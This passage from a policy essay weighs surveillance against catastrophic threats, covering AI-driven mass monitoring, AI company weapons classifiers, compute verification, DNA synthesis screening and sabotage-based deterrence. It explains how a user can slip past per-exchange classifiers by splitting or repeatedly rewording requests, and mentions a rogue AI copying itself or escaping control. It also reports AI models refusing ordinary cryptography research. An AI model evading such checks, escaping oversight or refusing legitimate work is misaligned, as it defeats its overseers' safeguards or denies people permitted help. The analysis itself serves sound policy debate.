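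Accounts differ on whether the government also tried to stop the research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the arrangements between the National Security Agency and the laboratories to "a secret regulatory regime". *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes VandeHei's report that the Trump administration had asked for a pause, and adds that Reuters confirmed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused. The next day, the agency disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

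### Free inquiry and the secrecy of the censors

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts caution about disclosing dangerous findings but opposes slowing down the search for them. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser 2026) argues that people can trust a cipher only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that a pause would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is a good one for cryptography. It is weaker for pathogens, because researchers who find a way to make flu deadlier can't remove the vulnerability by recommending a replacement, as cryptographers can when they find a flaw in a cipher.

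Restrictions can also block harmless work. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, reports that AI models have begun refusing to help his colleagues with ordinary academic research on cryptography that they would have helped with weeks earlier. He fears that the National Security Agency could end independent research in the field, as it has wanted to at various points over half a century. His fear has some precedent. US export rules treated cryptography as a weapon until 1996, and government agencies have placed hundreds of secrecy orders on patents related to it.

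Soghoian objects that outsiders cannot check the people who keep the secret. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have promised not to talk, and would lose access to further information if they did. He also asks whether the National Security Agency already knew about the weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them. He has no evidence that it did, and says only people with access to classified information could answer. But the agency both breaks codes and protects them, so it can benefit from a weakness that stays secret.

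A guardian that policed dangerous knowledge would have the same conflict of interest on a much larger scale. It would have to know every forbidden method to recognize one, and nobody else could tell whether it had suppressed a discovery for safety or to keep the advantage for itself. In cryptography, disclosure can partly solve this problem. Once people have replaced the weak systems, the companies and the government can publish what they found and when, and outsiders can judge whether the secrecy was justified. Nobody could safely publish a recipe for a pandemic without a reliable defence against it.

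## Monitoring communications and the use of AI systems

Inspections may miss someone who already knows how to make a weapon and needs only ordinary materials. But that person will probably talk to someone, look something up or ask an AI system for help, and an authority could monitor all of these activities.

### Content, metadata and the device

Content is what people say or write to each other. Metadata is information about the exchange, such as who contacted whom, when and from where. Endpoint activity is whatever happens on the device, including searches, unsent drafts and programs that never connect to the internet.

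Suppose two people plan to grow a pathogen. Metadata might show that a microbiologist began calling a member of an extremist group every week, and that both their phones then spent several nights in the same rented warehouse. Two people having an affair could produce the same records. The content of their calls would probably distinguish the two cases, unless they used code words. Software on the microbiologist's laptop could find a laboratory protocol that he wrote but never sent to anyone. Someone who works alone has few communications to intercept or trace, so monitoring his devices may be the only electronic way to find him. Bostrom's tags have cameras because monitoring devices would not reveal a flask on his kitchen table.

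Encryption protects content much better than it protects metadata. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so an agency that taps a cable or orders the messaging company to hand over messages gets scrambled text. The agency can often still learn who wrote to whom, because the company has to know where to deliver each message.

Encryption doesn't protect messages from software on the phone itself, because the phone has to show its owner readable text. Client-side scanning software can check messages before the phone encrypts them or after it decrypts them. Cryptographers and security researchers argued in 2021 that this amounts to bulk interception spread across every device, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The same article cites the child-protection organization IWF, which considers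 matching known abuse images effective and privacy-preserving. Both views have some merit. A program that only looks for images on a list reveals nothing about anyone's other pictures, but whoever controls the list can add to it, and the phone's owner would have trouble finding out.

Matching can only find copies of something the authorities already have. It might catch a known weapon recipe sent between phones, but not a new plan in the plotters' own words. To find that, the software would have to interpret what people write, and it would make many more mistakes.

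### The European dispute over scanning

The European Union has been arguing about such scanning since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse that critics call Chat Control. The original proposal covered encrypted messages, but by June 2026 negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave them out. An interim regulation, adopted in July and valid until April 2028, lets companies voluntarily scan unencrypted messages. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo do so, according to Reuter (2026) in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*.

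The negotiators still disagree about the permanent rules. According to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, at least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known and new abuse images and for grooming, in which adults try to win children's trust in order to abuse them. The European Parliament wants searches to cover only known images and to target specific users, with prior approval. Drawing on Council documents, Alexandersson (2026) reports in *Chat Control 2* that some member states oppose search orders against specific users, while others oppose orders that lead to indiscriminate scanning.

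A document leaked on 1 December then reopened the question of encryption. Ireland, which chairs the talks for the member states, had proposed dropping the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow companies to scan messages on users' devices. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). The next negotiating session is due on 8 December. If it fails, the interim regulation stays in force.

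This dispute is still unsettled after more than four years, even though it concerns a crime that almost everybody condemns and arose in a union of 27 countries with a common court. An authority that wanted to scan every phone on Earth for signs of weapons research would need many more governments to agree to a much vaguer search.

### The price of reading everything

Until recently, intelligence agencies' inability to examine everything they collected protected people about as well as encryption did. Ball, who worked on *The Guardian*'s reporting of Edward Snowden's leaks, recalls that the head of the US National Security Agency wanted to "collect it all" but that the agency could not analyse so much data in real time. When Congress asked for successes, the agency could point only to one $8,500 donation to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab.

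AI models can do the reading instead of people. Suppose each of 8 billion people speaks about 20,000 tokens a day. A token is a word or part of one, so this is around 15,000 words, which a person could read in an hour. Reading everything everyone said in a day would therefore take a billion people working eight-hour shifts.

A model doing the same job would read 160 trillion tokens a day, or 58 quadrillion a year. At 10 cents per million tokens, roughly what Google and OpenAI charged in 2025 for input to their cheapest models, this would cost $5.8 billion a year, or 73 cents per person. Bostrom's panopticon would cost $140 per person, or $1.12 trillion in total, so the reading would take up about half of 1 percent of his budget. At a dollar per million tokens, it would take up about 5 percent. The cost today is probably lower than the 2025 price implies because, according to Astral Codex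 Ten, token prices fall 98 percent a year.

The estimate is for a model that reads each day's speech once, without context from earlier days. But plots unfold over months, and a remark about renting a freezer means little by itself. Rereading the previous 30 days every day would raise the cost to $175 billion, though keeping short notes on each person could avoid most of that.

A cheap model would also raise many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one person-day in 10,000, it would raise 800,000 false alarms a day. A better model at $10 per million tokens could reread the flagged transcripts for $160,000 a day, and human officers would see only the transcripts it also flagged. Nobody knows how well either model would recognize a real plot, because there are few examples to test them on.

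The $5.8 billion also leaves out microphones, transmission and transcription. These would make up most of the cost of monitoring speech, but emails and text messages need none of them. Ball concludes that pervasive surveillance is now only a matter of policy and budgets. That is a little too strong as long as nobody records most conversations and encryption hides many of the others. But the cost of analysis will no longer stop a government that can get the data.

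### What intelligence agencies do with AI

Intelligence agencies say little about how they use AI, so outsiders rely on leaks, procurement notices and public statements. From these, Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that the agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data, and can probably map relationships, predict people's movements and pick out targets. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 wrote that their agencies used AI for tasks from summarizing to finding "key information in a sea of data". In 2025 Britain added £330 million to a fund that invests in national security technology, which may include AI. The United States reportedly used AI to review foreign students' social media accounts in a programme to revoke visas.

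American agencies have access to a lot of data that an AI could read. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026), testimony for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, lists social media, location data bought from brokers, and data from telephone and internet companies. In 2015 Congress banned the bulk collection of Americans' data under the main foreign intelligence law, but EPIC's *Government AI is Coming for Your Data* argues that agencies get around the ban by buying data. Removing names from the data protects people less than it used to. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) cites work by Lermen and colleagues in which language models identified the people behind anonymous text on a large scale.

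Most of this evidence comes from groups that campaign against surveillance. It shows that agencies have the data and the tools to have an AI read a whole population's messages, and that outsiders would have trouble finding out if one started. None of it shows that any agency has done this.

### How AI companies screen for weapons

A would-be attacker who lacks expertise might ask an AI for it, so monitoring AI use could find some plots without recording everybody's conversations. AI companies already train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons, and some also monitor use with classifiers, separate programs that read prompts and replies and block dangerous ones.

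A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss a determined user. He can break a project into questions that each look harmless, or reword a blocked request until one version gets through. If each rewording has a 1 in 200 chance of success, 500 attempts give him a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The hundreds of failed attempts would look very suspicious, but a reviewer can see that pattern only if the attempts are recorded.

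Companies therefore want to store conversations, while many business customers demand zero data retention, under which the company keeps no prompts or replies. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring businesses that used Claude Fable 5, then its newest public model, to let it keep their conversations for 30 days. It could keep flagged material for up to two years, and approved staff could read it. Many businesses declined to use the model. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* describes the compromises that followed. Anthropic planned to let customers hold the records on their own servers, where its software would scan them. OpenAI announced a system that would report only the type of activity it found. Both companies were mainly worried about cyberattacks, though the same records could expose work on a weapon. According to the article, the companies' software still has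 to read the text wherever it is stored, and neither company had said exactly what it would count as unsafe.

Detection also prevents an attack only if someone acts on it. In February 2026 a gunman killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned his account months earlier over scenarios of gun violence, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police. The company's leaders decided that the messages did not show a credible and imminent threat. As with Aum Shinrikyo's sarin, people had noticed the signs but did not act on them in time.

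Screening also misses anyone who uses an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own machines without the developer seeing what they ask.

### AI 2040 and the privacy of AI queries

The plan in *AI 2040* would close much of that gap by banning the training of new open-weight models after 2030 and moving nearly all AI chips to data centres that the United States and China can check. To make sure the chips were answering users' requests and not secretly training a stronger model, the two countries' inspectors would put optical taps on the cables, copy the traffic and rerun a sample of the requests to see whether the answers matched. They would need readable prompts for the reruns, although *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes giving inspectors only cryptographic fingerprints of most records.

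In a July 2026 essay, to which the AI Futures Project replied, a critic objected that these taps would make it technically trivial for governments to read almost anything people do with AI. In the scenario, nearly the whole economy runs on AI, so this would include business plans, product designs and the strategies of opposition politicians. The critic compared it to giving the government access to every file on your computer.

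The plan does provide for zero data retention, but the critic thinks the guarantee is thin. It sets three worldwide caps, measured in H100-equivalents:

- 100,000 for consumer use with zero data retention, and only with relatively weak models
- 100 million with "probabilistic" zero data retention, which presumably means that the operator keeps a random sample
- 100 billion with no such protection

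If the world reached all three caps, one chip in a million would offer full privacy and one in a thousand would offer partial privacy. The caps would matter less at first, since the world had only about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. But according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, the United States alone may have 5 billion by 2032 in the scenario, and the cap of 100 million is 2 percent of that.

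A hundred thousand chips could still handle a lot of private conversation. If each chip ran a small model at 5,000 tokens a second, everyone on Earth could have 5,400 tokens a day, or several pages of text. That might be enough to ask about an illness or a divorce. An AI agent doing somebody's job could use up that allowance in a couple of minutes, so most work by such agents would be open to inspection.

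The critic's more serious complaint is that nothing enforces even this much privacy. The plan has elaborate measures to stop either government from abandoning the limits on AI, including the power to destroy each other's chips, but none to make them honour zero data retention. Another participant in the discussion asked why the two governments would choose this plan over an identical one without the privacy rules. They would be negotiating with each other, and the people whose messages they could read would have no part in the negotiations.

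In its reply, the AI Futures Project questioned whether other plans would protect privacy any better. It argued that most of the alternatives it had considered would make abuse easier, because fewer companies and countries would have leading AI systems and the public would know less about their training and regulation. It accepted that governments might drop the privacy rules but said that this was equally a danger under the other plans. The one exception it allowed was Plan S, a nearly complete halt to AI development. This exception is doubtful, because *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that enforcing such a halt would take "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance".

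Some defenders added that the US government can already, in theory, read what people type into commercial AI systems. But it generally has to demand the records from a company and give a reason, and the company can object. A tap in the data centre would remove these obstacles. Astral Codex Ten makes the better point that OpenAI's staff already read alarming conversations and that zero data retention would end this for consumers. The caps would limit this benefit.

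The AI Futures Project also conceded that its plan would still work reasonably well if zero data retention were far more widespread and open-weight models were not banned. If so, much of the loss of privacy is unnecessary for preventing a rival superintelligence, and the case for it depends more on preventing mass-destruction weapons. One participant expected terrorists to engineer pandemics if open-weight models stayed legal. One of the scenario's authors agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but hoped that better defences would by then prevent the worst outcomes.

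## Ways to stop a threat without watching everyone

Near-total monitoring is necessary only if nothing less would work. A government could instead control something that attackers need, limit the harm an attack does, threaten anyone who prepares one, or delay a dangerous technology until better protection exists. Each still requires some monitoring, though usually of far fewer people.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

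Many biologists order synthetic DNA online from suppliers that make whatever sequence they request. If a supplier screens its orders, software compares each requested sequence with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. When it finds a match, staff check who the customer is and why she needs the DNA, and they can refuse the order or report it. A supplier therefore learns only about its own customers and what they are buying.

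DNA synthesis has become a more important chokepoint as building a virus has become easier. In 2002, when scientists first assembled an infectious virus from synthetic DNA, each nucleotide, or letter of the sequence, cost more than $10. According to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, the price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, and the number of people with the necessary skills has grown from dozens to many thousands.

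American suppliers of synthetic DNA used to screen orders voluntarily or vouch for their own compliance. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains its main rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorized. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

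Privately funded buyers of synthetic DNA are exempt from federal screening requirements. About 25 percent of American research on human pathogens receives no federal money, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the rest of the market, and many of the companies they would regulate want such a law. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of DNA manufacturers have jointly asked for one, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

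Scientists quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) welcomed the new US policy on synthetic DNA but listed further gaps. It doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use, although it encourages manufacturers to buy them back. The agency that has to test the screening software may not get enough money for it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that scientists can also modify DNA without ordering it, and she wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

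### How well screening works

Voluntary screening worked badly in a test described in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026). Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped DNA that they should have questioned, and only one asked for proof that the customer was authorized to have it. The orders were legal, and the test could not show how many suppliers missed the problem and how many noticed it but shipped anyway. Several told the researchers that they would lose customers to less careful competitors if they held up legal orders.

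The software seems better than this result suggests. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools in the age of AI-assisted*, Horvitz (2026) tested four programs their developers had updated to recognize dangerous proteins redesigned by AI. Two detected them robustly, and upgrades improved the other two. The main problem is therefore getting suppliers to use good software and act on its warnings. A legal duty to screen appears to help. After France publicized its rules in 2024, Edison and colleagues found that screening became much more common among companies serving French researchers, including some that had earlier turned down free software.

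Other countries have done less. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that Britain has only voluntary guidance, a bill in New Zealand has stalled, and China and India have no national policy. The European Union may adopt a law in 2027 with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Chinese suppliers have an estimated 40 percent of the world market, though some of the largest say they screen. American buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of purchases, and foreign suppliers would have to comply with a rule for the whole American market to sell there. Mehta and Hopkins therefore think such a rule could cover about half the world's orders.

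*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets goals for 2030 that more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90 percent recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90 percent applies only to suppliers that screen, about 72 percent of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. An attacker who picked a supplier at random would have about a 28 percent chance of getting through, and one who knew which suppliers were careless would have a much better chance. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep attackers from identifying those suppliers.

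A 72 percent detection rate is far below what a guardian might need, but that high a chance of a police visit would deter many would-be attackers. Those who went ahead would give investigators a name and an address.

Advanced AI chips are even easier to control at the source, since nearly all of them come from one company, but the controls become less effective as projects need fewer chips. DNA screening also becomes less effective as more laboratories make their own DNA.

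### Defences that work whoever the attacker is

A defence can protect people even if nobody identifies the attacker. For example, many kinds of virus pass into sewage from infected people, often before they feel ill. A laboratory can sequence the genetic material in a sewage sample and look for any new sequence that is becoming more common. Suppose that 100 people in a city of 10 million are infected and that the number doubles every three days. If sewage tests detect the outbreak at 10,000 infections and hospitals notice it only at 100,000, the tests give warning after about 20 days and the hospitals after about 30. Testing sewage helps more against a disease that spreads for weeks without symptoms, because hospitals would notice it even later.

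A sewage sample mixes waste from thousands of people, so it reveals almost nothing about any one of them. Testing the drains of a single house would be much more intrusive. Health officials can sample the air in places such as airports and hospitals to detect germs that barely show up in sewage.

An alarm helps only if people can then protect themselves. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If cleaner indoor air prevents half of these infections and masks prevent half of the rest, each infected person infects 0.75 others on average, and the outbreak shrinks. If each would normally infect ten, the same measures reduce that to 2.5, and the outbreak keeps growing.

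Filters and ultraviolet lamps can clean air. Far-UVC lamps give off short-wavelength light that damages microbes but hardly penetrates human skin, so they can run while people are in the room. Researchers know less about the effects of exposure over many years. If ventilation replaces a room's air twice an hour and a device cleans the equivalent of another six roomfuls an hour, the concentration of airborne germs falls to about a quarter of what it would be with ventilation alone.

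Reusable respirators would protect the workers who supply food, water and electricity. At an assumed $30 each, 800 million of them would cost $24 billion, about 2 percent of what Bostrom's panopticon would cost in one year.

Governments are far from having such a system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American one "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), from a Harvard project led by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, treats COVID-19 as a stress test that existing monitoring failed. As that title implies, good defences may also discourage attacks, because a state gains less from releasing a pathogen that its enemy can contain. People who want destruction for its own sake might still try.

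Programmers can also make software harder to attack by using languages that rule out common kinds of error, or by proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Such a proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong or an employee gives away a password. AI can find flaws for attackers to exploit or for defenders to repair. Secure computers would make it harder for a rogue AI to copy itself or steal resources. They might also reduce the number of systems that count as rivals, since fewer could defeat or escape the guardian.

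In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for speeding up technologies that favour defenders. He called this "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive or decentralized. He argued on political grounds that people turn to a powerful protector where attacking is easy, whereas good defences let them stay both safe and free. He gave mountainous Switzerland as an example. Households can use some defences, such as air filters, without having to trust a world authority.

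His argument is strongest for germs and software and weakest for superintelligence, because nobody knows what would protect people from a hostile one. Defence may also continue to lag behind attack. A vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, and filters don't protect against a nuclear bomb.

### Threatening to sabotage rival AI projects

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence for superintelligence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the central claim that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. A superpower that was behind would probably threaten to sabotage its rival's project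 first.

A state would begin with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a rival's training run. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Each side would know that the other could do this, so neither would make a bid for superintelligence. This approach needs no world authority, and nobody has to read the public's messages.

But each state would need excellent intelligence about where the other's projects are and how far they have got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal suggests. Nuclear deterrence requires less observation, because a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss. Under MAIM, a state has to act before the decisive moment, which might be a change to an algorithm inside a building that looks no different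 from outside.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the proposal does not draw clear lines that states could monitor, and doubts that sabotage could stop a rival's progress. If a state has a 70 percent chance of discovering a secret project in time, and sabotage then works 70 percent of the time, the project still has a 51 percent chance of surviving. A government that expected superintelligence to make it permanently dominant might accept those odds. Sabotage may also only delay a project, since engineers can restart a training run from a saved copy.

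If AI laboratories became very hard to hack or infiltrate, states could deter one another only by threatening missile strikes, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable. A false alarm could then start a war. States therefore have some reason to let inspectors in, because a government that can show its project is harmless is less likely to be bombed.

MAIM plausibly describes how two superpowers might behave as long as superintelligence requires huge data centres. It offers almost no protection against a small group, because a state cannot threaten people it hasn't identified.

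### Buying time

Under Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, people would delay dangerous technologies until protective ones arrive. Bostrom points out that a new weapon may at first need specialized equipment, so for some years only the staff of certain laboratories could use it. Vetting those few people carefully would reduce the risk while others worked on a defence.

The least intrusive way to delay research is to stop paying for it. Suppose the US government stopped funding a line of work on human pathogens and private funders kept paying for the remaining 25 percent. If progress is proportional to spending, the work would take about four times as long, so a two-year project would take about eight years. This requires no monitoring, but it fails if the research is profitable or another country wants it.

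An enforced delay is a temporary ban, so somebody has to check that people obey it. In 2025 Buterin suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. Officials would need control over industrial-scale AI chips, but not over people's phones.

It is also hard to slow AI without slowing the defences it could help build. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's uses in biological defence deserve at least as much attention as its dangers. A delay is therefore most useful if it targets the most dangerous systems and leaves scientists free to design vaccines with the others.

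Bostrom accepts that delay does not solve the problem if attack keeps its advantage no matter how far technology advances. He also counts tools that detect covert weapons programmes as protective technologies, so following his principle could lead to more monitoring.

### How much monitoring would remain

The table estimates what an authority would still have to monitor if it relied mainly on one of these approaches.

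| Threat | Chokepoints | Defence | Deterrence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State superintelligence project | Moderate: chip factories, chip sales and large data centres | Still extensive at AI sites, since no known defence would be enough | Heavy spying on a few governments and laboratories | Moderate: inspections of data centres and leading researchers |
| Small-group AI project | Moderate while it needs many special chips, near-total if home computers are enough | Somewhat less, if secure software can contain the AI | Ordinary policing for people who fear prison, near-total for the rest | Moderate at first, rising as algorithms improve |
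| Engineered pandemic | Limited: DNA orders, machines and customers, but this misses anyone who avoids them | Very little of individuals if defences hold: pooled sewage and air | Ordinary investigations, which won't deter people who accept punishment | Limited: laboratories that do the riskiest research |
| Nuclear weapon | Moderate: uranium, plutonium and the plants that make them | Almost as much as now, since no defence is reliable | Watching other states' arsenals, plus safeguards against theft by groups | Moderate: trade in enrichment technology and inspections of plants |

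Only the row for small AI projects includes near-total monitoring, and the need for it depends on how small the necessary equipment becomes. Preventing a pandemic would also require near-total monitoring if an attacker could avoid every supplier and defences failed.

Authorities can combine these approaches. In an earlier example, eight capable people, each with a 10 percent chance of success, together had about a 57 percent chance of causing a pandemic. Suppose chokepoints stop 90 percent of attempts that would otherwise succeed, and defences contain 90 percent of the remaining outbreaks. The combined risk falls to 0.8 percent, the same as under a panopticon that stops 99 percent of attempts. If each layer stops only 70 percent, the risk is about 7 percent.

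This assumes that the layers fail independently. But someone skilled enough to get past screening might also choose a germ that spreads despite the defences. Even a small yearly risk adds up over a century, so the defences would have to keep improving.

### Dangers that nobody foresaw

Bostrom accepts that targeted measures are useful. He suggests that a few closely monitored companies could provide all synthetic DNA, so that nobody could simply buy a synthesis machine. But he says such measures give only "partial protection against a limited set of possible black balls". DNA screening would not stop a bomb made of glass and metal. People can design a targeted measure only against a danger they have foreseen, whereas a system that watches everybody could in principle be used against unforeseen dangers too.

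This is a good objection to chokepoints but a weaker one to defences, because some defences are quite general. An air filter removes an unknown germ as well as it removes flu. Universal surveillance is also less general than it seems, since its software could miss a weapon its engineers had never heard of.

A remedy that covers every danger also has to be judged by its burdens and risks. DNA screening inconveniences some biologists, whereas a panopticon records everyone every day, even in years when no black ball appears. Suppose that the yearly chance of an unforeseen technology that would devastate civilization is 1 in 1,000, and that universal surveillance would prevent half of these disasters, reducing the yearly risk by 1 in 2,000. Anyone who considers a lasting tyranny equally bad should reject the surveillance if it adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of one. If it adds only a 1 in 10,000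 chance, the surveillance may be worth having.

Nobody knows either number, and Bostrom does not try to weigh one against the other. People unsure about both have good reason to start with clean air, secure software and DNA screening, which would do much less harm than a panopticon if the feared technology never arrived.

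## Turnkey totalitarianism

A panopticon that worked against bomb-makers would also work against anyone else. Critics call this danger "turnkey totalitarianism" because the means of total control, like a house that is ready to move into, would already be in place. A government would only have to decide to use them.

### Binney, Snowden and Sanchez

The phrase became widely known through William Binney, who worked for decades at the US National Security Agency. According to Privacy SOS, he helped automate the agency's worldwide eavesdropping and left in 2001 because he thought it had started violating the Constitution. In April 2012 he held his thumb and forefinger close together and told the journalist James Bamford, "We are, like, that far from a turnkey totalitarian state." Bamford was writing about a $2 billion data centre the agency was building in Utah. According to EFF's summary of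 his article, the agency planned to store complete emails, phone calls and internet searches there.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked National Security Agency documents, warned of "turnkey tyranny". He said that only policy restrained the agency and that a future leader could cite a crisis to remove the restraint.

The writer Julian Sanchez, whom Bostrom quotes, made the same point in 2013 by imagining a government that installs compulsory cameras in every home. For many years, officials switch them on only with a warrant. Sanchez thought the cameras would be hard to remove and too powerful if controlled by people who were panicked, malicious or too sure of their own judgement. Bostrom accepts that building such a system creates a risk "even if one does not intend for the key to be turned".

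### Capacity, authority and use

All three warnings are about capacity, meaning what a government's equipment, data and staff would allow it to do. Capacity differs from authority, which is what the law permits, and from use, which is what officials actually do. In Sanchez's example, capacity is total but authority is narrow, and officials may do even less than the law permits.

People who argue about surveillance often confuse a government's capacity for surveillance with how it uses that capacity. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, argues that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans. An official who replies that the Pentagon obeys the law has not answered this claim, because it is about capacity.

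A surveillance system usually takes years to build, but a frightened legislature can widen the authority to use it within weeks, and officials can change how they use it in an afternoon, with or without permission. Having no cameras therefore protects people better than a law against switching them on, because a government would have to install them first, and people may notice.

### Why good intentions are not enough

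To stop any small group from preparing an attack, a panopticon has to detect people who meet, plan and gather supplies in private. Opposition movements usually start the same way. The system could stop them too, once somebody had set its software to detect them.

Even a system built with good intentions creates a risk, because its builders will not always control it. Suppose, for illustration, that a new government takes office every five years and that each has a 2 percent chance of being willing to turn the system on its opponents. The chance that at least one such government takes office is 33 percent within a century and 55 percent within two. Voters can normally remove a bad government, but one that knows all its opponents' plans might prevent this, so a single bad government could be enough.

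A system designed to catch 8,000 plotters a year might also be able to control eight billion people, because a government may need to arrest only a few of them to frighten the rest. Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, observes that after Stalin's death the Soviet government had to jail only a few thousand dissidents a year to keep the country afraid. If 3,000 arrests a year were enough for the Soviet Union's roughly 280 million people, the same rate worldwide would be about 86,000 a year. The officers in the earlier panopticon example reviewed almost that many alarms every day.

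The argument is much weaker against narrow surveillance systems. Even a repressive government couldn't find dissidents with a seal on a uranium store or a sample of a city's sewage. The argument applies to systems whose operators can change the target by changing the software. Unfortunately, that same flexibility would make a panopticon useful against dangers nobody had foreseen.

Bostrom says his argument supports only the capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes. This is a sensible limit on authority, but a government could use the same cameras that catch bomb-makers to catch people printing political leaflets.

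### A system on standby

Bostrom's suggestion of building the system early and barely using it could mean keeping the cameras off until an emergency, or recording everything from the start and storing it under seal. Recording from the start is more useful to investigators, who could look back at how a plotter prepared. It is also more dangerous, because a later government would inherit a record of what everyone had said and done before they had any reason to be careful. If the cameras had stayed off, that government's opponents would at least have a chance to notice them being turned on and adapt.

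Bostrom argues that building a surveillance system carefully in calmer times might reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism, compared with building nothing, if it makes it unnecessary for a government to build a worse one in a panic after some disaster. The careful version could include safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties to approve any use.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a crisis that leads to a hurried system, and a 30 percent chance that a hurried system ends in tyranny. Waiting then carries a 6 percent risk of tyranny, and a careful early project with a 4 percent risk would be safer. But if the chance of such a crisis is only 5 percent, waiting carries a 1.5 percent risk, and the early project would be more than twice as risky.

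The reply also depends on the safeguards surviving the crisis. A frightened government could strip them from an existing system much faster than it could build a new one. If this happened in half of all crises, and the stripped system was as dangerous as one built in a hurry, the early project in the first example would carry a total risk of about 7 percent instead of 4, and waiting would be slightly safer. Bostrom's reply therefore works only if the safeguards are hard to remove in an emergency, when officials will most want to remove them.

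### Why totalitarian regimes ended

How bad a tyranny is depends heavily on how long it lasts. The totalitarian governments of the 20th century killed more than 100 million civilians, by Caplan's count, but the main ones did not last long. He mostly concludes that their short duration was lucky rather than inevitable.

Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies, and Caplan sees no serious internal opposition that would otherwise have removed Hitler. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their governments were most secure when they performed worst, while millions starved, so Caplan rejects the idea that the Soviet and Chinese systems changed because they had become unworkable. He attributes the changes to new leaders who no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain those systems. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private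 hands, and Gorbachev began moderate reforms that got out of his control.

Caplan thinks the new leaders softened mainly because freer countries existed. Officials could see that people there were richer and happier, and the most senior officials saw it best because they had the most contact with foreigners. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea has, but it would then fall behind its neighbours and might eventually be too weak to resist them. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours, so it could stagnate for centuries without risk of conquest, and its officials would have no direct evidence that people could live better.

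### Would surveillance make a regime last?

Caplan does not think that better surveillance alone would make totalitarianism last longer, because police using ordinary methods already controlled the public. The real threat to totalitarian regimes was "closet sceptics within the party", and he doubts that cameras would expose them. He worries more about brain scans, genetic screening for obedience, and drugs that would let a dictator live forever.

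This part of his argument has become less convincing. Gorbachev recalled in his memoirs that on the night before he became leader, he told his wife that the country could not go on living like this. They were walking in the garden because they avoided serious conversations indoors. One of Bostrom's tags would have recorded the remark, and a language model could have flagged it for less than a cent. A careful sceptic might never say such a thing aloud, but he would have to keep quiet for decades and would have trouble finding allies.

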